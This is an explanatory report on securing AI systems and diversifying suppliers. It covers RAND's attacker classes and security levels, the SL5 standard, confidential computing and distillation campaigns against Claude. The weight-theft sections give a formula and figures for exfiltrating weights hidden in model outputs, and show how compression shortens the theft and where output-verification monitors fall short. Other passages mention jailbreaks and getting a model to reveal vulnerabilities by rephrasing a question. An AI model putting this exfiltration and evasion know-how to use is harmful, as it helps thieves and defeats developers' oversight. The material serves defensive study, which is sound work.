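# Securing AI systems and diversifying their suppliers

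## What an AI system depends on and what can go wrong

AI security is the protection of AI models, and the data, software and machines around them, against theft, tampering and disruption. Supplier diversification means keeping more than one source for something a business needs, which for AI may be chips, computing power or the model itself. The two are connected because hardly any AI service comes from a single company. A firm that gives its staff an AI assistant has usually built only a small part of it. The rest comes from suppliers and their own suppliers, and a problem at any of them can affect the firm.

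### The path of one request

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI assistant to summarise a customer's file. The handler types the request into an application, which the insurer may have bought or built itself. The application fetches the file, adds some standing instructions and sends everything on as one message.

In many companies the message goes next to a gateway, software that sends requests to one of several models through a common interface. The gateway stores the insurer's access keys for each model supplier and applies its rules about which model gets which request. A firm with only one supplier can do without a gateway. Either way, the customer's file has left the insurer once the message reaches an API (application programming interface), which lets a company's software send requests to a model the company does not hold.

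On the other side of the API, serving software checks the key, queues the request, runs the model and returns the answer. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, which the trade publication SecurityWeek describes as the model's encoded knowledge. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage.

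Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains why they matter more than anything else a developer owns. To rebuild a model from nothing, a rival needs the training data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. Someone with the weights needs only enough computing for inference and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which an expert may be able to infer from the weights themselves. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so the training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. Development has since become far more expensive. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research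 and development in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

The weights and serving software run in a data centre that the developer often does not own. Anthropic rents most of its computing from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The data centre contains accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design these chips but rely on specialised factories to make them, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. The insurer's assistant could not run without such a factory, even though the insurer has no contract with TSMC and may never have heard of it.

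An AI system also depends on its training data. The system does not use these data when it handles a request, but they shaped its weights months earlier, and a flaw in them can appear in the summary that the claims handler reads. Developers often collect training data from public websites or buy them from commercial aggregators, so they have much less control over the data than over the weights.

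Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the supply chain into broader layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) and applications. They point out that the big technology companies are expanding into all of these layers. There are therefore fewer independent firms than a list of layers suggests. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from Anthropic's share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the company with computing, compete with it, have invested in it and buy its models.

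The insurer could shorten the chain by using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run. It would then run the serving software itself, on its own machines or rented ones, so the file need not go to a model developer at all. An OECD article on such models explains that some are more open than others, since a developer may publish the weights but little documentation, or attach a restrictive licence. The insurer would give up some quality, though perhaps not much. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release such models safely, estimates that they take only a few months to catch up with closed ones.

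### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort failures by which of three properties the victim loses, and AI companies and their customers have already lost all three. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody alters a system without permission, and availability means that the service is up when people need it.

In March 2023, Meta lost the confidentiality of its LLaMA language model when the weights, which it had meant only for approved researchers, leaked onto the internet. RAND cites this leak and a later one at the French developer Mistral as evidence that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. Such leaks are irreversible because a company cannot recall the copies that strangers have made.

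The clearest recent loss of integrity happened at the gateway, in LiteLLM, a popular free package that programmers download from PyPI, the public library of Python software. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into two versions of it. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. In one version the code ran only when a program loaded the package, but in the other, installing the package was enough to run it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). PyPI quarantined the package within hours. By then the code had been collecting cloud credentials and server keys from the machines it reached, according to the security firm Trend Micro, so the attack also breached confidentiality. Victims noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their computers, and a more careful attacker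 might have gone undetected for much longer.

An AI system can become unavailable without any attack, and security measures cannot always prevent it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. Customers that relied on Fable lost their service unless their software could switch to Opus, with some loss of quality.

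The three aims can conflict. A developer could protect its weights very well by keeping them off any network, but then customers could not use the model. RAND notes that commercial models have to be online through an API, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. The conflict affects hardening, the general name for measures that make a system harder to break into, corrupt or disable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design meant to withstand the most capable states. Strict partitions and one-way data links protect the weights, but the operators have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

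### Five classes of attacker

How much hardening is worth paying for depends on who is likely to attack. RAND's 2024 report divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research methods, reproduces the definitions. The most capable attacks in each class are roughly what the following people could carry out with the following means.

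| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
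| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
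| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The budgets understate a state's resources because they leave out reusable tools it has already paid for. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations in the class with the same number.

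RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. They agreed much more about what the less capable attackers (OC1 to OC3) can do than about the most capable (OC4 and OC5), and many of those with a national security background said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. OC3 includes both criminal gangs, which have to break in, and disgruntled researchers, who already have access. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences overlap only partly.

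Headcounts may also mislead now that AI can do some of the work. The definitions allow for this because they cover operations *comparable* to the work of ten professionals, which one person with good enough tools could carry out. According to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the June order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models could find the same ones, which would mean the ability is already widespread.

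An ordinary company can be at risk even if no state would bother to attack it. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about the theft of research methods rated several routes as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems, tricking employees and tampering with shared software. Such attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's own lapses.

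### Developers, customers and the further supplier

A model developer needs to protect its weights, because a single theft cannot be undone. Its customers usually hold no weights, but they need to protect their data, such as an insurer's claims files, and their ability to keep working when a supplier fails.

Anthropic is more tightly bound to its suppliers than many of its customers are to Anthropic. Its contracts for computing run for between one and twenty years, and it owes much of the money even if its customers use little. Many of those customers, Kahn reports, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, although Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who sign non-cancellable contracts for several years. A customer that is free to leave may still need months to do so. The US Department of War broke with Anthropic in March 2026 after a dispute over the military use of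 Claude. Three months later it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, so up to a third may not yet have been moved. It also said that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

The department was describing concentration risk, which arises when many users, or many functions within one firm, depend on few suppliers. The June order showed the risk to many users, when one letter to one company took two models away from all its customers at once. The usual remedy is diversification, or multi-sourcing, which means having more than one supplier able to provide the same input. A second supplier is of little help when the first one stops if nobody has tried its model on claims files.

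Suppose the insurer signs up a second model developer, tests the new model and sets its gateway to switch over when the first model fails. It would then run out of models only if both developers failed, and an order like the one in June would at most lower the assistant's quality. A cloud failure could still stop the assistant if both models run in the same data centres, and so could a failure of the gateway, which every request passes through. If the insurer divides its everyday work between the two developers, both handle customers' files, so a leak at either one is enough to expose files. The gateway also holds two sets of keys that an attacker could steal.

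A developer that adds a cloud provider faces the same tradeoff with higher stakes. Anthropic wrote software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several clouds, partly to depend less on any one supplier. But a model can run only where its weights are, so each additional cloud that serves it needs a copy. RAND lists less secure extra copies and vendors with access to information among the ways weights can be stolen. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus of a less serious leak, that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and use it to compete.

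Whether to add a supplier depends on which failures it would prevent and which it would add, and these differ by layer. For example, a second model developer receives every claims file that the insurer sends it, while a second chip maker need not see any.

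## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A developer that loses a cloud provider can eventually find another, but it can never recover stolen weights. Most plans for preventing such theft use the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels and recommends measures for each. The report deals only with theft, not tampering or outages. It excludes open-weight models because anyone can download them. Its advice is for developers that keep their weights private, though it also covers customers running such models on their own premises.

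### How RAND arrived at its levels

RAND drew on published literature and its 32 experts to list 38 "attack vectors", or ways that the five classes of attacker might reach the weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff, planting an agent among job applicants and staging an armed break-in. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented expected such attacks to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six others came from government, six came from the security industry, two specialised in insider threats, and four were independent AI experts who had once worked at leading developers.

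The experts then scored each vector from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, took corrections and held workshops where they could debate them. Many experts had given ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are a considered middle position rather than a calculated average.

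RAND used these scores to assign most defences to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector the defence blocks. Eight vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to criminal gangs and insiders but higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore those vectors. RAND then adjusted the resulting lists with the experts, because real attackers combine several vectors.

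The levels are therefore organised expert judgement, and the lower levels have stronger support than the higher ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

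### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives the main additions that concern the weights themselves.

| Level | Storage and copies | Access to the weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights inside the company's own systems, with encryption where practical | Access controls, access logs, multifactor login | No set number |
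| SL2 | Servers only, never personal devices; monitoring of every copy on the network | Hardware security keys; logs of all sensitive interactions | No set number |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated machines | Narrow software interfaces; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Isolated storage with hardware limits on outgoing data | Specialised hardware at external interfaces; confidential computing | Four |
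| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use | Supervision of everyone who enters | Eight |

Reducing the number of copies comes early because many other protections depend on it. A developer cannot monitor or restrict access to a copy it has forgotten about, and strong protection for the main copy does little good if a research team has left another on an ordinary server. SL1 and SL2 otherwise consist mostly of good general practice. RAND advises companies with modest budgets to buy standard security products because home-made ones are likely to introduce new flaws. But SL2 offers no protection against insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level.

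Under SL3, developers assume the attacker is already inside, as an employee or with an employee's account. The main defence is a narrow interface, meaning software that accepts a request and returns a result but has no command for copying the weights. This is practical because most researchers need to run a model or train it further, but hardly any need the full file of weights. The interface also limits what an outsider can do with a stolen password.

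At SL4, the developer relies on specialised hardware instead of ordinary software and general-purpose machines at the most critical points. For example, a device on the outgoing line can cap how much data leaves, regardless of how the software behind it is configured. RAND also wants the developer to vet its investors, test employees' integrity from time to time and let the security team refuse other departments' requests for exceptions.

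At SL5, secrecy takes priority over keeping the service running. For example, RAND says engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that serving a model to customers at that level would require further research, including on new hardware with an interface designed for AI work.

### How long a theft takes

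The sheer size of the weights helps the defender. A thief inside the network has to get terabytes out, and the longer that takes, the more chances the developer has to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put this into a simple formula. They assume that the thief has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can get data out only by hiding it in the answers. The number of days needed is

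T = M·c / (E·N·s)

and the chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − p)^T

Here M is the size of the model and c is the fraction left after compression, so sixteenfold compression means c = 1/16. The formula works only with this fraction, although the paper's wording, "the multiplicative reduction in model size", could suggest c = 16. E is the amount of data the service sends each user per day, N is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The developer's chance of detecting the theft on any one day is p.

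Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, the accounts the thief controls receive a total of 1,000 gigabytes a day, and the developer has a 2% chance each day (a figure invented for this example) of noticing the theft.

| Case | Days needed | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The whole outgoing channel is usable | 1 | 98% |
| Output checking leaves 0.5% of the channel | 200 | about 1.8% |
| The same, after sixteenfold compression | 12.5 | about 78% |
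| The same, after fourfold compression | 50 | about 36% |

A defence that looks very strong against theft of the original weights file can be weak if the thief compresses the file first. How weak depends on how much a thief can compress a leading model, and there is little evidence on this.

The sixteenfold figure comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). A thief can compress a model further than ordinary users can, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently straight away and the thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. To test how much further, Brown and colleagues cut the storage from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.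 A model with random weights given the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the compressed weights had kept most of the original model's knowledge. The reduction from 16 bits to 1.15 is about fourteenfold, not sixteenfold, which would give the thief in the example 14 days and a 75% chance.

The thief did much worse with a larger model. Compressing Qwen2-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, to about 1.5 bits per parameter cut its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, and it still lost five points at three bits. It also got only a twentieth as much retraining, so it is unclear whether size or retraining made the difference. Brown and colleagues suspect that very large models compress better, because the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed close to their original values even at 0.1 bits each. But they did not test whether the compressed Llama could still answer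 questions.

Many developers have also already used part of the possible compression. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models compressed by a factor of two to four to save memory. If the stored weights take up only four bits per parameter, a thief who shrinks them to one bit reduces their size fourfold, as in the last row of the table.

The kind of output a service sends its users can affect how long theft takes even more than compression does. Brown and colleagues estimated the inputs to their formula for a model of roughly GPT-4's size, with 1.8 trillion parameters, and a thief who controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output. If the service sends only text, the formula gives 6,000 days to steal the uncompressed weights and 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the times drop to 118 days without compression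 and less than four days with it. As one remedy, they discuss generating images, speech and video on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights need to send out only text.

The formula omits some factors that help the defender. It keeps p fixed, although a thief who moves more data each day would probably be easier to spot. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the developer's own servers, which the developer might notice.

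Brown and colleagues tried to protect the weights themselves, with modest success. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, which would add about a day in the example. A digital watermark in the weights was more promising. It took a tenth of a second to compute, recorded where and when the developer had deployed that copy, and survived ordinary further training. It can help a developer trace a theft and take the thief to court, but it does not prevent the theft. The researchers did not test whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

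### Checking what the model sends out

The 0.5% figure in the example comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's defence relies on a language model's answers being much more predictable than they look. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed should get nearly the same answer. Rounding differences between computers leave real doubt about the token at only about 2% of positions, so there are few places to hide data in an answer.

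The developer keeps a log of requests, answers and seeds. A separate server takes a random sample from the log, runs the same model again and flags tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to produce. A thief who hides weights in the answers must then either send data fast enough to get caught or send it very slowly. Checking takes less compute than answering because the model can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The reported gain in throughput is three to five times for short texts and more for long ones.

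The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel with the check in place, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. That percentage is an upper limit for any scheme that hides data in the accepted tokens. The researchers did not stage a theft, and they expect a real thief would usually achieve less. They also acknowledge that a determined attacker might find prompts that leave more room for hidden data than ordinary conversations do.

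The false-positive rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻² in their summary but as 10⁻²% in their list of results. For every million honest tokens checked, the higher rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the lower one 100. A security team could perhaps investigate 100 false alarms but hardly 10,000, so a developer would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before relying on the method.

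The guarantee also holds only if the thief can get the weights out no other way than through the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the log or the checking server, that the thief cannot predict which answers will be checked, and that nobody can steal a disk. The checking server also needs a trusted copy of the model, so the developer has one more copy to guard.

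Delaying a theft for long enough can be almost as good as preventing it. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, a thief who needs 200 days to extract a model's weights ends up with something close to what is by then free. But if compressing the weights cuts that time to two weeks, the stolen model is still among the best in the world.

### Protecting weights while they are in use

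Encryption can protect weights on a disk or in transit, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to use them. If a developer rents its computing, the unencrypted weights are on machines that someone else runs. Confidential computing is meant to protect them there by having the hardware set up an area that even the cloud provider's management software cannot read. Before the developer sends any weights, the chip proves with a cryptographic signature that it is genuine and running approved code, a step called attestation.

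RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators now offer it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the delay it adds at about 10% to 20% and reports that most inference still runs without it.

The main weakness of confidential computing is physical access. Earlier researchers had shown that a recording of the traffic between a computer and its accelerator could be enough to reconstruct a neural network exactly. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting the traffic, but it leaves the accelerator's own memory unencrypted because decrypting the weights at every step would slow the chip too much. Although the hardware controls which software may read that memory, Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probes the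 chip directly could still recover the weights. They base this warning on the chips' design, not on a new attack, and they are promoting their own defence, which scatters the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is hard to piece together. They say it is meant to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, take a similar view of the hardware. They note that on Nvidia's Blackwell, the isolation of the accelerator's memory depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so the accelerator cannot protect its memory on its own if that processor fails. They add that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Confidential computing therefore lets a developer rely less on trust in a cloud provider's software and remote administrators, but the developer must still trust anyone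 who can open the server.

Confidential computing also makes it harder to use several suppliers. Every machine that helps run the model must support it, and Jain and colleagues point out that one unprotected machine or one accelerator of a different kind breaks the protection. A developer that spreads its work over several makers' chips, as Anthropic does, has to secure each type separately, and its model is only as secure as the least secure type that runs it.

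### A standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues' standard is the most detailed attempt so far to turn SL5 into building plans and purchasing requirements. The first draft appeared in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project started a year earlier that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. The group wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. For now, it asks developers only to prepare, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, chiefly buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff.

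The buildings follow the US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. They have shielding against stray electromagnetic signals, double-door entrances that admit only authorised people, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. The network inside has no outside connection. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave is in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it.

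The limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent a theft that nobody notices. In Brown and colleagues' formula, it makes the time T so long that p hardly matters. But the developer has to account for compression when setting the limit. If an enclave could send out one gigabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days, but only about 63 if the model were first compressed sixteenfold.

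A limit this strict also hinders legitimate work. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data between them. Under the standard, any data above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make such training infeasible and are asking for ideas. One speculative suggestion is to carry disks between the sites once a day.

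Chips take the longest to change. The standard calls for accelerators that control their own memory, encrypt the data they send each other and resist physical tampering. A chip maker has to build in these features before it finalises the design, so developers need to ask for them years ahead. A developer that buys from several makers has to persuade each one to include them.

Having more than one supplier can also strengthen security. Where encrypted traffic runs between buildings, the standard requires two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different manufacturer. A spy who knows a secret flaw in one brand still has to get past the other. Outages become more likely, though, because the link goes down if either device fails. Adding a fallback supplier instead makes outages less likely but weakens security.

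The standard is meant mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a developer may earn more from its best model by using it internally than by selling access, so it could accept keeping the model offline. This avoids the problem RAND pointed out, that commercial models have to be online, but doesn't solve it, because a developer that wanted to sell the same model to the public would have to run it elsewhere under weaker protection.

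### Where the leading developers stand

Leading developers are well short of SL5. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3.

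The difference matters less than it may seem, because RAND offered its levels as a guide, not a pass-fail test. Two competent reviewers could well disagree about whether a company meets a given level. The rating also rests on the accounts of two anonymous people, but it fits what specialists say more openly. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading developers does not reach SL5. Senior security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the group's standard, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

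If the reported rating is right, the two companies can stop most individual hackers, and perhaps most criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but they could not count on stopping even a routine operation by a leading state.

### The cost in research speed and staff access

Developers have not adopted the higher security levels partly because many of the measures would slow the research that keeps a company competitive. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

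Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer could not secure its weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to a few dozen. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argued that narrow interfaces can ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run experiments on a model but cannot copy it poses much less of a threat. The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate users.

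Under the SL5 standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights. Every program, even one for studying how the model works internally, would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it entered the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the disruption to research by allowing quick, unreviewed experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, on machines with no direct access to the weights.

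Staff would also give up some privacy. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. From the third level up, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they would also have to give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they would face restrictions after leaving the company. Only people at the fifth level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

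### Whether a private company can reach SL5

Vetting is where a private company is weakest compared with a government. Under the standard, applicants fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it can legally access. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private substitute but leave open whether it is good enough. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the authorities or new laws.

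The US government also reserves some of the best equipment for itself and its contractors. Only they can get encryption devices that it certifies to a higher grade than the one in the standard, or use its programme of trusted chip factories. RAND expected in 2024 that a developer would need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place.

Developers could arguably reach SL5 on their own, because much of the work needs no official permission. They can put up shielded buildings, negotiate with chip makers and limit outgoing data. They also need SL5 only for their most dangerous models, and under the standard each company decides which models cross the threshold. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, which is less than perfect security.

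The timetable may be a bigger obstacle than the missing legal powers. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. Their target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, so the protection could be ready only after the models it is meant for. The SL5 Task Force considers that likely unless developers change course. A developer could then delay its strongest model, or keep it offline under whatever protection is ready, but either way it would lose revenue while its competitors kept selling their models.

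## Copying a model through its interface and leaking research methods

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anyone with an account can ask the model questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Developers also have secrets that are not in the weights, such as which training methods work, and an employee can reveal one in a phone call.

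### How distillation works

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". At each step of a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it a probability q(v). Training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A developer distilling its own model can read p directly. An outsider usually sees only the token y that the teacher's software picked, and trains on −log q(y) instead. Averaged over enough answers, the two come to the same thing, so an outsider can make up for the missing probabilities by asking more questions.

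A teacher model can also write practice tasks for the student model and grade answers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals doing with Claude. The teacher's reasoning text is especially useful because it shows the student each step towards an answer.

Attackers can work out some of a model's weights from its answers, without access to the weight files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have used ordinary API access to recover the embedding matrices of OpenAI models, which are a small part of each model. Experts disagree widely about how much further such attacks could go.

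A distilled copy is usually worse than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. But they can look comparable on selected benchmarks and cost far less to make, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*.

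Distillation at this scale also cannot replace ordinary training. US agencies estimate that Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens of text, whereas even the small Qwen2-1.5B was trained on about seven trillion. The copier therefore needs a capable model of its own, which the distilled answers improve in the areas they cover. It also has to keep extracting new answers. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the company behind the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

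### The 2026 disclosures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later made two larger accusations against Alibaba. The first was in a June letter to US senators, reported in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The second was in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, as summarised in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

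| Company accused | Anthropic's statement | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | June | Nearly 29 million | Claude's capabilities in general |
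| Alibaba | September | 151 million | Reasoning text from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the first three companies used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

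Kratsios's memorandum, NSTM-4, followed on 23 April. In it he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). He promised to share intelligence with US developers and to explore ways of holding the perpetrators accountable. The Next Web pointed out that the memorandum is not binding and announced no sanctions.

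The government made more specific accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies from February, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

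Several developers and the government describe the same large-scale querying, so the evidence that it happens is fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence that these companies owe most of their progress to it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI sector relies on distillation. Counts of exchanges may also overstate the amount of distillation, because the agencies say MiniMax used Claude for everyday programming as well.

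Some of the agencies' dates also conflict with release dates. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 first appeared. Sonnet 4.5 could have helped train only later versions of R1 and V3.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain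 Chinese models.

### What the defences cost honest customers

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of false accounts. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often abused the programmes for these groups. Honest applicants now have to provide more proof to get access. The checks do not stop an attacker who uses a real customer's stolen API key, which ClawBeat lists among the methods in Anthropic's September report.

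Rate limits, which cap how much each account can use, are weak against a campaign spread over many accounts. In the campaign Anthropic reported in June, 25,000 accounts made nearly 29 million exchanges, or about 1,160 each. Even if all the exchanges had taken place in one month, each account would have averaged fewer than 40 a day. A programmer can easily use that many, so a cap low enough to stop the campaign would also stop ordinary work. The agencies suggest looking for suspicious use instead, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.

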